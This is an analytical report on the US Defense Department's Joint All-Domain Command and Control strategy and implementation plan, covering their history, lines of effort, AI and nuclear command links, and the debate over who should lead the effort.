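# The Pentagon's 2021 JADC2 Strategy and 2022 Implementation Plan

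## How the strategy and the plan came about

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the US Department of Defense's concept for sharing data and decisions among its forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, faster than an enemy can react. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed a classified strategy for it in May 2021, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a classified implementation plan in March 2022. The Pentagon released an eight-page unclassified summary of the strategy the same week. Since 2023 the department has called the effort CJADC2, adding "Combined" to stress the role of allies.

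### Command and control, and the swivel chair

Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces. It includes gathering and sharing the information the commander uses to make decisions, picking a target and finding the right weapon for it, and getting the order to the ship or battery that will fire.

Much of this work happens in large operations centers, and a good deal of it is manual data entry. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes the routine in *Defense Command and Control* (2025). Data come into the center from several systems and appear on separate displays. An analyst reads each display, works out what matters and types it into another system, a process GAO calls "swivel chair" analysis. Some of the retyping is done because the incoming data may have different classification levels or incompatible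 formats. The process is slow. Another problem, which matters more every year, is that software that could sort through large volumes of data, including artificial intelligence, is of little use while the data sit in separate systems.

Under JADC2, data would move between military systems automatically. GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) gives a hypothetical example in which an aircraft spots a threat and automatically transmits what it sees to a carrier strike group, whose commander then orders surface ships to strike. Pentagon officials have also compared JADC2 to Uber, as Hoehn reported to Congress in *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022). Uber's software matches a rider with a driver by position, distance and travel time, and JADC2 software would match a target with whichever unit could best attack it. Unlike Uber, though, JADC2 may have to work while an enemy tries to jam its networks.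 JADC2 is meant to help commanders act faster. Joint doctrine has them plan air operations 72 to 96 hours ahead, but officials argue that a future war may leave them hours, minutes or even seconds.

The department's formal definition is much looser than these examples, and it is hard to think of a military system it would exclude. *Jointly planning to ensure sensor, shooter technology dominance* (Bailey, 2020) reports that in March 2020 the department defined JADC2 as "the art and science of decision making" together with the ability to turn decisions rapidly into action, across all domains and with partners.

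### Why the services' systems do not connect

The military services (the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force) organize and train American forces and buy most of their equipment. Eleven combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a function, direct those forces in operations. A service choosing a radio therefore considers its own needs first, and a commander who had little part in the purchase has to deal with the difficulty of connecting it to another service's network. GAO found that the department and the services had historically put the performance of individual systems ahead of their ability to exchange data with others.

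In January 2023, GAO reported that the Air Force's two fifth-generation fighters, the F-22 and the F-35, could not share information, partly because each had a communication system designed and bought for that aircraft alone. Communication between services is unlikely to be better, and Hoehn describes Army tactical networks that could not interface with those of the Navy or the Air Force. The obstacles are often basic. Two radios may use different frequencies, waveforms or message formats. A gateway, which receives one protocol and rebroadcasts in another, can connect them, though sometimes only by using a less protected signal.

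The Pentagon had already tried to solve the problem by buying new radios. The Joint Tactical Radio System, which began in the mid-1990s, was to replace 25 to 30 families of radios with a single family that software could reprogram to work with any network. The Congressional Research Service, which published Hoehn's report, treats the program as a warning for JADC2. In 2005 the version for ground vehicles and helicopters had a projected range of three kilometers, when ten were required, and it was too large, heavy and power-hungry for the helicopters. The department canceled the program in 2011, after some 15 years and about $15 billion. For JADC2, the Joint Staff instead sought agreement on how systems should structure the data they send, and let the services keep their various radios.

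By then the services had again started separate programs. The Air Force set the first requirements for its Advanced Battle Management System in 2018. The Army followed with a series of experiments called Project Convergence, and the Navy with Project Overmatch, a largely classified effort to link ships with one another and with the other services. Each program was meant to connect sensors to weapons, but nothing yet required the three to connect with one another.

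### From the first goals to the public summary

The Joint Requirements Oversight Council issued the first department-wide statement of goals for JADC2 in a memorandum of 16 July 2019. The council, a group of senior officers from the services led by the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, decides which military needs count as joint requirements. It determined that JADC2 must provide a secure environment for sharing data on threats across domains, and must link headquarters to forces closely enough for them to carry out decisions faster than an adversary. The council expected to revise these goals as it learned more.

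On 31 January 2020, Deputy Secretary David Norquist ordered the creation of a JADC2 Cross-Functional Team (CFT), a standing group drawn from across the department. Inside Defense (2020) reported that Norquist, in a memo marked "for official use only", assigned the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, and the Vice Chairman, Gen. John Hyten, to launch the team.

The Joint Staff's directorate for command, control, communications and computers, known as J6, drafted the strategy under Lt. Gen. Dennis Crall of the Marine Corps. The 505th Command and Control Wing's *Joint All Domain Command Control Framework Belongs to Warfighters* quotes Crall as saying of the framework, "It belongs with the warfighter." According to Edwards (2020), in *Lt. Gen. Dennis Crall Offers Update on Joint All-Domain C2 Strategy*, the draft was about 80 percent complete by December 2020, and Crall expected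 it to contain nine to eleven lines of effort, or broad areas of work. The final version had five: data, people, technology, nuclear command and control, and information sharing with allies and other partners.

Austin signed the strategy on 13 May 2021, and Crall announced it at a Pentagon briefing on 4 June. According to the official account, *DOD Looking for Advanced Command, Control Solution* (Vergun, 2021), the signature added momentum to experiments already under way. Crall told reporters that before the strategy "we had no northern star", according to Air Force Times; now the Joint Staff could compare a service's experiment with a line of effort and ask which parts complied. In AFCEA's *Signed JADC2 Strategy Provides 'Teeth' to Complicated Effort*, Crall warned that the services' projects might be unable to work together if left alone for long enough.

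Crall promised an unclassified version that summer, and Janes understood that it would be ready within weeks, but it had not appeared by the end of the summer. The implementation plan was also delayed. Toward the end of 2021 it was waiting for the deputy secretary's approval, and Brig. Gen. Robert Parker, then head of the CFT, expected its release "in the coming weeks", as FedScoop's *JADC2 Cross-Functional Team adds new Transport Working Group* reported.

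Hicks signed the plan on 15 March 2022, and the Pentagon released the summary of the strategy on 17 March. Crall briefed the press on the plan on 18 March, according to the date on a photograph in Chase's *Lt Gen Crall briefs JADC2 implementation plan* (2022). In Lopez's *JADC2 Implementation Plan Finalized, Signed by Defense Leadership*, the only explanation Crall gave for the difficulty of producing the plan was that it was "so comprehensive". A little awkwardly, Crall had already said "Now it's delivery time" in June 2021 (Nextgov, *Defense Secretary Approves JADC2 Strategy*, 2021), before the department had produced the plan that was to settle who would deliver what. In March 2022 he told reporters, "This is the year of delivery."

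### Who signed, who coordinated and who had to do the work

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed the strategy. Deputy Secretary David Norquist signed the order that created the cross-functional team (CFT), and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the implementation plan.

The cross-functional team was responsible for coordination. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) gives the team oversight of the strategy's implementation and describes its members as generals, admirals and civilians of equivalent rank from the combatant commands, the services, the defense agencies, the Joint Staff and the secretary's office. The deputy director of J6 chaired the team. Parker held that post at the time of the strategy, according to SIGNAL Magazine's *JADC2 Cross-Functional Team Adds Data Transport Group*. The Chief Digital and Artificial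 Intelligence Office, which the deputy secretary created in 2022, later provided a co-chair.

GAO counted seven working groups below this senior level in January 2023. They identified needs, recommended ways to fill gaps and coordinated exercises with the military departments. Five covered data and standards; capability needs; research, engineering and architecture; demonstrations and assessment; and acquisition. A sixth, for transport and communications, was added in late 2021. Parker told FedScoop the reason was that common data standards are of little use without a way to move the data. Five operational planning teams worked alongside the groups on specific high-priority problems, such as how commanders keep track of operations that span several regions. One team inventoried the department's spending on command and control. The chair told GAO that the team lacked the people to do its job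 on time, and a 2022 personnel review recommended adding ten.

The CFT could make recommendations, but higher bodies made the decisions. Crall told AFCEA that a proposal would start in the team, where every interested party had a seat and could object. It would then go to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which could turn it into a formal requirement. After a ranking of risks and investments, it would reach the Deputy's Management Action Group, which is co-chaired by the deputy secretary and the Vice Chairman and considers the department's largest questions of money and management. Crall thought the requirements step had been the weak one in the past: "Without requirements people do what is right in their own eyes."

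The implementation plan names an office of primary responsibility for each task. For example, the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering had to find and introduce common standards for sending commands between machines. Most of the equipment and software had to come from the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, through their own projects and budgets, because JADC2 had no budget line of its own. The Department of Defense called this arrangement an "overlay". It conceded in the summary that the existing processes of the services and agencies "routinely produce domain-specific capabilities", but it kept those processes and added JADC2 on top of them. There was soon disagreement over whether the CFT had enough authority to make the overlay work.

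### What the public can read

Both the strategy and the plan remain classified. Only the strategy has a public summary, which sets out its aims, five lines of effort and six guiding principles, but gives no deadlines, costs or measures of success.

There is no equivalent for the plan, so outsiders have to piece it together. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Release of Joint All-Domain Command and Control Implementation Plan* (2022) describes the plan as detailing "plans of actions, milestones, and resourcing requirements" and naming the organizations responsible. In Lopez, Crall added that it prioritizes tasks, explains how to measure them, and lets each office see what the others are working on. Both descriptions come from the people who wrote and approved the plan, and they cover its form much more than its contents.

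The most useful descriptions of the plan come from auditors who read classified papers. GAO reported that the plan gives each task a deliverable for the current fiscal year and, where needed, a schedule for later ones. GAO also relayed the department's admissions in the plan that it had been slow to prioritize joint needs and to reward the services for meeting them, and that current projects did not follow common data standards. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025) found that the plan requires a foundation for data-centric security, which protects the data itself as well as the systems that hold it. The published version of that report is redacted, and the plan's full list of tasks, most of its deadlines and its resource figures have not been made public. Even the Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress,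 noted in January 2022 that it had reviewed neither the strategy nor the plan and was relying on officials' public statements.

Crall's announcement and GAO's 2023 report both date the strategy to May 2021, which means the services worked for ten months under a strategy with no approved plan. GAO's 2025 report, however, lists the strategy as originally signed in March 2022, the same month as the plan. The table in that report most likely uses the date on the strategy's public summary. A reader relying on the table would wrongly conclude that the department produced the strategy and the plan together.

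## The five lines of effort and the tasks under them

In its public summary of the strategy, the Department of Defense divides command and control into three functions, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and then sets out the five lines of effort. The functions describe a commander's work during an operation, while the lines cover what the department has to build, write and teach beforehand. In a hypothetical case from GAO, an aircraft spots a threat and a carrier group's commander orders ships to attack it. A single strike like this would draw on most of the lines at once.

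### From the aircraft to the ship

The department defines "sense" as the ability to collect, combine and share data from every domain and from friendly, enemy and neutral sources. The aircraft's radar track would enter a "data fabric", a set of shared interfaces and services through which separate systems find and exchange data. The fabric is supposed to span all ranks of command and all security levels, so a headquarters ashore could see the same track as the carrier.

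The carrier group's staff then has to make sense of the track by working out whether the contact is hostile, what it will probably do next, and which ships can reach it. The department also includes predicting the enemy's intentions and what American and friendly forces will do in this step. Software would do much of the sorting through automatic exchanges between machines that draw data straight from the sensors, so analysts would no longer have to transfer it between systems by hand.

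"Act" covers the commander's decision and the delivery of the order, including how well the ship's captain understands it. It also covers what happens if the order never arrives. Under an approach called mission command, subordinate commanders learn their senior's intent well enough to act alone when communications fail or there is no time to ask. A captain cut off by jamming could still fire if that served the intent. One of the strategy's six guiding principles has commanders train with sensing and communications "severely impacted or completely disabled".

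### Data

The data line of effort is the most specific of the five. The department wants a minimum set of metadata tags, which are labels that describe data, such as when and where a sensor recorded it. It also wants standard interfaces, common access rules, and IT standards that JADC2 systems must meet. GAO's January 2023 report lists sample objectives and tasks for each line, drawn from the department's documents. One task for the data line is to publish the department's data holdings in a catalog, with common specifications for connecting to them.

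In the naval case, the carrier group's software could look up the aircraft's feed and how to request it in the catalog, then use the tags to determine whether the track is ten seconds or ten minutes old, which matters a lot when aiming a missile at a fast target.

The department also has seven general goals for its data, including making it accessible and secure. These two goals conflict. In the summary, the department wants US forces and their partners to be able to find and access "any data and information from all warfighting domains", at every level of war. Taken literally, that would let an intruder in one system see into many others. A second task on GAO's list is to identify tools and practices for protecting the data, which suggests that in 2022 the department had not yet settled how to do so.

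### People and permission in advance

Training and doctrine make up much of the second line. Leaders are to learn to operate across all domains, and wargames and exercises are to focus on command and control, so that a carrier group's staff, for example, would have practiced using data from an aircraft before needing it in combat. GAO also lists an annual "posture review" under this line, in which the cross-functional team compares forces' existing command and control with what the strategy calls for. The department approved the first review in July 2021, two months after Austin signed the strategy. From 2023, the reviews were also to measure progress on the implementation plan and guide its revision.

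The most consequential passage is about authorities, meaning permissions to do things such as open fire or jam a radar. The Department of Defense expects AI tools to create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities". Today the carrier group's commander might have to ask a higher headquarters for permission, and a fast computer is little help while the commander waits for an answer. With a pre-approved authority, the headquarters would grant permission in advance, to take effect if a defined event occurs. Bundling would combine several permissions, perhaps for a missile strike and the jamming that protects it.

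Bundles might also ease a problem raised by outside analysts, according to the Congressional Research Service. Commanders traditionally receive authority within one domain, so it is unclear who would decide on an action that crosses several. GAO's list includes a task to develop the "procedures and legal instruments" that such authorities require.

Pre-approval and mission command both save time, but a captain acting on a senior's intent judges the situation as it is, while a headquarters that approves a strike in advance has to judge one it can only imagine. The outcome then depends on how the triggering event is defined and who decides that it has happened. The department does not explain in the summary whether a person must confirm the event or whether software could do so. Elsewhere in the summary, it tells commanders to train for conditions in which "adversary intentions are ambiguous",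 which is when a rule written beforehand is most likely to go wrong.

### Technology, and one task followed through

The third line covers the networks that would carry the aircraft's track to the carrier, and software for planning, logistics and the timing of strikes. The department wants communications with no single point of failure and with "multi-level security", which lets one system handle data of different classifications. This would allow an aircraft with secret sensors to send a ship a target's position without sending the rest of its data.

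An official quoted by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command said it would take five to ten years to replace hardware-based systems, particularly those in aircraft. The official described new joint radios that can be reprogrammed with software as the long-term solution. The canceled Joint Tactical Radio System was based on the same idea.

GAO's list of tasks includes a roadmap for AI and a "reference design" to guide developers. The department also issued a JADC2 Reference Architecture, a technical design covering the period to 2030 that specifies how systems must exchange data. The cross-functional team could only make recommendations, but in April 2022 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council directed the military departments to conform to the architecture as they developed their JADC2 capabilities.

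GAO describes one of the plan's tasks in enough detail to trace it from assignment to delivery. The research and engineering office was assigned to produce common standards for commands between machines. Such a standard defines which messages exist and what each field in them means. If an aircraft's computer and a ship's computer both use it, the ship can act on the aircraft's report without anyone retyping it.

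The Air Force has a standard of this kind, though nothing public shows that it is the one in the plan. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI)*, it establishes a set of messages for commanding airborne systems. The government owns it, so no contractor can charge for its use or keep it secret. The service released version 2.5 in 2026 (U.S. Air Force, *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard*, 2026). A standard for one family of aircraft is much easier to agree on than one for a whole military. In 2019, RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon, joined a multiyear effort to help the department understand the difficulty of creating a universal language for command and control. By then, the department had many standards initiatives for its own systems, for civilian agencies and for allies.

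The research and engineering office had until the end of the second quarter of fiscal year 2022, 31 March 2022, to deliver. Officials told GAO that they delivered a first version in February, a few weeks before Hicks signed the plan on 15 March. The office presumably worked from a draft, since the plan had been waiting for approval since late 2021.

By August 2022, the cross-functional team's documents showed almost all of the plan's critical tasks on schedule. That may overstate progress, because an office can meet its deadline for the standards task by delivering a first version. The work that matters to the carrier group is putting the standard into its aircraft and ships, which happens later. GAO does not report how many systems had adopted the standard.

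### Where artificial intelligence comes in

The summary mentions AI in three places. In the executive summary, AI is among the things JADC2 will enable forces to use to act faster than an adversary can decide. Under "make sense", AI and machine learning will "help accelerate the commander's decision cycle". In the passage on people, AI tools lead to pre-approved authorities. The summary's text on technology does not mention AI, although GAO's list puts the AI roadmap and AI development under the technology line of effort.

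All three mentions concern speed, and the department does not say what the software would decide or recommend. The Congressional Research Service is more specific. It says algorithms would process data from many sensors to identify targets, then recommend the best weapon for each, whether a missile or a cyberattack. In the naval case, the commander would see a labeled target and a suggested ship. The commander would still formally make the decision. But the Service warns that commanders may not understand the information behind a recommendation or the process that produced it, and a commander with seconds to decide can do little to check either.

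When Crall announced the strategy in June 2021, he presented it as providing the governance for rapid integration of AI, according to Diplomatic Times' *Pentagon Seeks Advanced Command, Control Solution To Link Data Networks To Warfighters* (2021). The summary contains very little of that governance. The Pentagon had adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and had a separate policy on autonomous weapons, but the summary mentions neither. The closest it comes is a footnote saying that forces will collect and use data in accordance with US law and department policy. The footnote is attached to a sentence about access to data and does not mention AI, though it could be read as covering the principles, since they are department policy.

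This omission is weak evidence about the strategy itself. The classified texts may cover both policies at length, and both applied to the department whether or not an eight-page summary repeated them. Still, a reference would have taken only one sentence. *Statement of Charles A. Richard* (Richard, 2022) included such a reference nine days before the summary came out. In that written statement to the Senate, Adm. Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces, said his command would apply AI in ways consistent with the department's ethical principles.

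At the hearing that day, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Richard what role AI would play in future non-nuclear command and control. According to the transcript from U.S. Strategic Command (2022), Richard talked about the overlap between JADC2 and nuclear command but did not answer her question about AI.

### The nuclear line

Under the fourth line of effort, which the summary covers in one sentence, JADC2 will "collaborate and integrate" with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) "where appropriate". NC3 consists of the satellites, radars, aircraft and command posts that warn the president of an attack and carry the president's orders to the nuclear forces. CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes two layers of NC3, a "thick line" for daily business and crises and a more survivable "thin line" that keeps the president connected to the defense secretary and the combatant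 commanders.

The tasks GAO lists are exploratory. Officials are to identify policies, requirements and capabilities that would serve both nuclear and conventional command, and to use demonstrations to test where integration would work. This line of effort would matter to the carrier group only if the group's strike relied on something nuclear forces also use, such as a communications satellite or a bomber that can carry either kind of weapon.

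Richard had no doubt that the two should overlap. When Senator Mike Rounds asked about the separation between them, Richard said it had never been complete. C4ISRNET's *How JADC2 is improving nuclear command and control* (2022) quotes him as saying, "We never have, and we will never be able to achieve that." An aircraft on a nuclear mission needs to know where other aircraft are, if only to avoid them. Conventional networks can also serve as a backup for nuclear ones. And the country could not afford two entirely separate systems; the Congressional Budget Office had put the cost of replacing the old NC3 systems alone at $77 billion between 2019 and 2028. However, some part of nuclear command must always meet a higher standard, because it has to withstand the worst attack planners can imagine.

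This is in some tension with Richard's written statement, which cites the redundancy and "relative isolation" of nuclear command systems as reasons for confidence that they would work under cyberattack. Each new link to a conventional network adds redundancy but slightly reduces isolation, and whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the link.

Critics worry instead that sharing systems between conventional and nuclear forces could accidentally turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. In *For Better or For Worse*, Acton (2019) explains that in a war between the United States and China or Russia, each side would want to blind the other's conventional forces by attacking satellites, radars and communications, some of which also serve nuclear forces. The attacker may intend only to win the conventional battle, but the victim sees its nuclear command weakening and cannot be sure why.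 It may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming, or that it must use its nuclear weapons before it loses control of them. Acton thought the danger was growing because conventional and cyber weapons were improving and the United States was relying more on dual-use systems, with fewer backups than in the Cold War.

Peczeli and Bahney (2021) reached a similar view in a study in support of Strategic Command. They judged dual-purpose command and control to be a more important source of instability than keeping nuclear and conventional forces in the same place or fielding weapons that can carry either kind of warhead.

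Klare (2020), in *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, applied the worry specifically to JADC2. His main evidence is an interview in which Gen. John Hyten, then Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called JADC2 and NC3 "intertwined", but added that some nuclear elements would have to stay separate "because of the unique nature of the nuclear business". Klare infers that JADC2 will automatically feed data on conventional fighting into nuclear warning systems, and that this could raise alert levels in a crisis. Hyten expected NC3 to operate within significant parts of JADC2, but he did not describe any automatic feed into the assessment of a nuclear threat.

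In the fullest reply, *Unraveling Entanglement*, Snyder and Blanc (2023) call the concerns overstated and the risks manageable. Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles and so has an interest in the answer, commissioned the RAND study. They conclude from Cold War documents that the United States never had separate systems. It built a few dedicated ones, such as rockets that would broadcast launch orders, but relied on general-purpose communications for much of the rest. Some sharing is unavoidable, since a radar generally cannot tell whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear warhead. Separation would not reassure an enemy either, because the enemy could not verify it without constant and intrusive inspections. And if many systems can carry a nuclear order, losing one of them matters less.

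The last argument is the best of these, but Snyder and Blanc acknowledge a drawback. If losing one system matters less, an enemy has less reason not to attack it. They also concede that a president might misread such an attack or, surprised by how quickly the systems failed, escalate too soon. Their history damages Acton's case less than it first appears. It refutes the idea that the Cold War systems were safely separate, but Acton's case depends on conventional weapons now being able to reach those systems, and Snyder and Blanc accept that this has changed.

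The remaining dispute is mostly about the size of the risk, because the proposed remedies are similar. Acton wants militaries to design command systems that are less likely to come under incidental attack or better able to survive it, and to put a senior official in charge of the problem. Snyder and Blanc want the Pentagon to work out in advance how its systems would fail under attack, tell its leaders, and decide above the level of any single service how much is shared. Either remedy would have fitted easily among the tasks under the fourth line of effort. None of the examples GAO published mentions escalation, though the classified plan may. Outsiders also can't judge how much risk JADC2 adds without knowing which nuclear functions the department considers "appropriate" to connect.

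### Allies and other partners

The last line of effort would matter to the carrier group if the aircraft or the nearest ship belonged to an ally. The Department of Defense's ideal is for every approved partner to be able to see and act on data from every other partner's command systems. It concedes that large coalitions, new missions and changing technology continually hinder this.

Some of the obstacles are legal, so an allied destroyer might have a compatible radio and still not be allowed to receive the aircraft's track. The tasks GAO lists include building a secure means of exchange and updating the agreements that govern what the United States and its partners may share. Another task is to write a strategy for collaboration across the combatant commands. Each command has its own networks for working with partners, so an ally that operates with two American commands may need to connect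 twice. The department's Inspector General later chose this line of effort for a separate evaluation.

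## The case for the approach and the case against it

Few people objected to the strategy's aims. Even Todd Harrison, who led aerospace research at CSIS and was one of the effort's most persistent critics, said in April 2022 that "the vision is strong", according to USNI News' *Panel* (2022). Critics objected to the strategy's method, which leaves the Army, Navy and Air Force to build their own systems with their own money and relies on a coordinating team to make those systems work together.

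### Why the authors chose an overlay

The Department of Defense presents JADC2 as an approach that "transcends any single capability, platform, or system", so there is no single thing to buy. According to GAO, the implementation plan states that JADC2 cannot fit within a single program of record, which is an acquisition effort with its own approved, continuing place in the budget. A fighter, a destroyer and an infantry brigade need different equipment, and the services already run the programs that supply it. The approach depends on everyone who develops command systems agreeing to use JADC2 as the common guide to spending.

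The fullest defense of this position came from outside the Pentagon, in CSIS's *Pathways to Implementing Comprehensive and Collaborative JADC2*. Cynthia Cook and three colleagues drew on almost 20 interviews with unnamed officers, officials and contractors. In a traditional program, they explain, the department writes a requirement, holds a competition, buys the winner's product and uses it until a replacement is due. This works poorly for cloud storage or machine learning, which change at commercial speed. Each update to one service's system can also break its link to another's, so the work of connecting them never ends. The brief cites the Army's Future Combat Systems as a warning, since that attempt to build a networked force failed even though it involved only one service.

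Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing, helped pay for the brief and could benefit from its recommendation to buy some technology as a continuing service. The brief's point about updates is still sound.

Crall valued Austin's signature because it let him check the services' projects for compliance. Breaking Defense's *SecDef OKs JADC2 Strategy* went further in June 2021, saying that the secretary's office now had "teeth" and that Crall had a "whip hand" over the services and industry. Crall himself called the services' experiments "very complementary" so far. Checking compliance is useful, but it is much weaker than the authority to stop a project that doesn't comply.

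Crall told reporters in March 2022 that without the plan's assignments and milestones, the department would have "a really neat story, a grand idea" but would produce nothing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Announces Classified JADC2 Implementation Plan, Unclassified Strategy* also quoted Hicks as saying that JADC2 was "delivering capabilities beginning now" and reported her statement that its funding would continue. C4ISRNET reported Crall's claim that the plan had already informed the fiscal year 2023 budget request because the department's leaders had followed its development. If so, the approach had some influence on spending within its first year. But Crall gave no figure, and he said the department had not worked out JADC2's total cost.

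### A public text too thin to judge

On the day the summary came out, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s JADC2 strategy* called it "a bit of a damp squib" because it mentioned none of the seven "minimum viable products" that senior officers on the Joint Staff had spoken about. These were basic first versions of things like software tools and cloud storage for shareable data, on which later work would depend. Bryan Clark and Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, also called the strategy "short on details" in *The Pentagon should focus JADC2 on warfighters, not service equities*.

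Companies had a practical reason to want more information, since they could hardly build to a standard they couldn't identify. Margaret Calomino of the defense contractor L3Harris told the April 2022 panel that industry was working with as many of the services as it could to find out what would become the "joint standard".

One reply is that the missing detail is in the classified plan. Crall gave two reasons for keeping it there: the order of priorities would reveal which vulnerabilities worried the Pentagon most, and the milestones covered contracts it had yet to award. These are good reasons to withhold deadlines and rankings, but they don't explain why the summary omits the seven products, which officials had already discussed. On 18 March, the day after the summary's release, Crall named two of them to reporters: DevSecOps, a way of building software in which security checks and updates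 are continuous, and a "mission partner environment" for exchanging information with allies. Since he could describe these publicly, the department could have included them in the summary.

The reply also depends on the classified documents containing what the summary lacks. They do set out who must deliver what and by when, at least for the current year. But GAO's auditors, who read classified papers, reported in January 2023 that the department had not identified which existing systems would contribute to JADC2. Publishing the plan would have answered only part of the question Harrison asked in April 2022, "what are we looking at?"

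### Whether a coordinator can move the services

The dispute over the cross-functional team's authority matters more, because a better summary would not resolve it. Officials from four of the team's seven working groups told GAO that the military departments did not have to carry out the team's recommendations, and that the team might struggle to keep up momentum as a result. GAO interviewed representatives of only four groups, so every group it asked apparently made this complaint. These officials worked for the secretary's office and the Joint Staff, which would probably benefit from stronger central authority.

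The team's chair disagreed. If the team and a military department could not agree, the chair could take the matter to higher bodies, including the Deputy's Management Action Group, for direction and a funding decision. The chair thought the real shortage was staff. The Joint Staff had endorsed the ten extra posts recommended in the 2022 personnel review and proposed them for the 2024 budget request.

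Formally, the chair could appeal to the deputy secretary, who outranks the services, but in practice such appeals suit a few large disputes. In DefenseScoop's *OSD moving to corral the military services for JADC2* (2022), Robert Work, a deputy secretary in the Obama administration, said the group met almost weekly, sometimes twice a week, and might take up a different subject each time, such as shipbuilding or missile defense. Systems often fail to connect because of many small choices about message formats and interfaces, and the chair could not bring each of those to the deputy secretary. The service secretaries and chiefs also have standing invitations to the group, so the chair would be complaining about a service in front of its leaders.

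Hicks, who co-chaired the group, did not seem to think the arrangement was enough. In August 2022 she told reporters that neither she nor Austin was satisfied with the state of advanced command and control, even though the team's documents that month showed almost all critical tasks on schedule. A defense official close to her told DefenseScoop that she saw a need for "additional, high-level oversight".

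Hicks blamed much of the problem on "the lack of a technical architect". Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall had similarly told her that the Joint Staff was producing documents on doctrine and strategy, but the department also needed someone to define the engineering and impose "some discipline to get the services wired together". This complicates the case for more authority, because even a team with full control of the services' budgets would need an engineering design to enforce. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council had ordered the departments that April to follow a JADC2 architecture, and Kendall's complaint four months later suggests that the order alone had not produced the discipline he wanted.

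### Calls for someone in charge

Harrison had wanted a single leader since August 2021. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lack of JADC2 Coordination Across Services is ‘Recipe for Disaster,’ Analyst Warns* gives his reasons. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System might work well for a few thousand aircraft but fail for the Army, which has to connect hundreds of thousands of soldiers and their equipment, and the Air Force had no mandate to solve the Army's problem. If the Army and Navy built separate networks, connecting them all could become an unfunded afterthought. Harrison proposed a joint program office led by one service, probably the Air Force or Space Force, since much of the data would pass through space.

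Harrison's example also gives a reason not to put the Air Force in charge. If the Air Force's network doesn't suit the Army, Air Force leadership could make the mismatch worse. His next brief, CSIS's *Battle Networks and the Future Force*, widened the options to include a new agency or a lead combatant command. By April 2022 he was saying there were "no easy answers" about who should lead.

In July 2022 officials inside the services began calling for stronger central direction. Doug Bush, the Army's head of acquisition, suggested a joint office modeled on the one that coordinates defenses against small drones. That office had set priorities across the services and got money moved to urgent purchases, which Bush said the services would not have managed on their own. About two weeks later Wanda Jones-Heath, principal cyber adviser to the Air Force and Space Force, said that "someone needs to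 just push us where we need to go". She doubted that the cross-functional team was pushing hard enough, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force official* (2022). Service officials rarely ask for more outside control of their own programs, so their complaint carries more weight than the same one from a think tank. Still, the Army oversees the drone office that Bush used as his model.

According to CSIS, Crall favored some centralization but publicly resisted a single joint office to manage the services' programs. Cook and colleagues warn that such an office could leave each service with less suitable equipment, and that the extra coordination could cause delays. In the office's favor, one of their interviewees said it would give Congress a "forehead" to "thump" when systems failed to connect.

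Work also thought an office like the one for the F-35 fighter would be a heavy undertaking, requiring staff from every military department and a three-star officer to run it. He thought the easiest change would be for Hicks to hold monthly meetings of the management group on JADC2. But he wanted someone to set standards and punish departures from them, and he cited the 1991 Gulf War as an example of why. The Air Force could not transmit its air tasking order, the document that directed the air campaign, to the Navy's carriers, so paper copies had to be delivered by plane.

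The Pentagon's response was modest. In October 2022 Chris O'Donnell, a senior acquisition official, announced an Acquisition, Integration and Interoperability office under the secretary. Shephard Media's *Congressional criticism prompts creation of new office to oversee JADC2* tied the move to worries in Congress about the services' parallel projects. But *Pentagon setting up office to speed JADC2 integration across military* (Demarest, 2022) quoted O'Donnell as saying "I would never say the services are too siloed", though he did want "more jointness". According to DefenseScoop, the office also had to start without asking for much money.

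The Pentagon's Acquisition Integration and Interoperability office (AI2) opened in January 2023. According to its official page, published by the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), its job is to analyze joint missions and help "influence resourcing recommendations". Critics had already complained that a coordinator without a budget could not direct the services, and the Pentagon added a second coordinator without a budget.

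Hicks also wanted the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to build the software layer between the services' systems. Kendall said Hicks had asked the office's head, Craig Martell, to pull the effort together, and added, "Hopefully he'll be able to." Another official told DefenseScoop that Hicks had issued no new directive on the office's role in the preceding weeks.

In 2026 it was still unsettled who was in charge. On 23 February the Air & Space Forces Association, a private group that supports the Air Force and Space Force, wrote to the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Its letter, *Optimizing the Management Structure for the Development of CJADC2* (2026), compares the effort with Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States. Golden Dome has one four-star manager, Gen. Michael Guetlein, who has a $175 billion budget and a deadline at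 the beginning of 2029 and reports directly to the deputy secretary. CJADC2 is one of many duties of the CDAO's head, who since August 2025 has reported to an under secretary rather than the deputy secretary. The association plainly favors the Golden Dome arrangement, but it asks Congress only to order a study of the best structure.

The comparison shows that responsibility for CJADC2 is much less clear than for Golden Dome, but it is weaker evidence that a single manager would succeed. Golden Dome had not yet delivered its shield when the association wrote. Guetlein also has a defined system to build and the money to build it, while a CJADC2 manager would need authority over hundreds of systems that belong to other programs.

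Clark and Patt thought JADC2 was already too centralized, with officials in Washington writing universal standards for hundreds of networks. They argued that such standards worked for landline telephones but that war demands more flexibility. They also noted that most units don't work with another service until they arrive in a combatant commander's region. They proposed starting with a few pressing problems in the Pacific and connecting the forces already there or on their way. They cited Ukraine, where fighters had improvised networks from drones, cell phones and Starlink satellite terminals.

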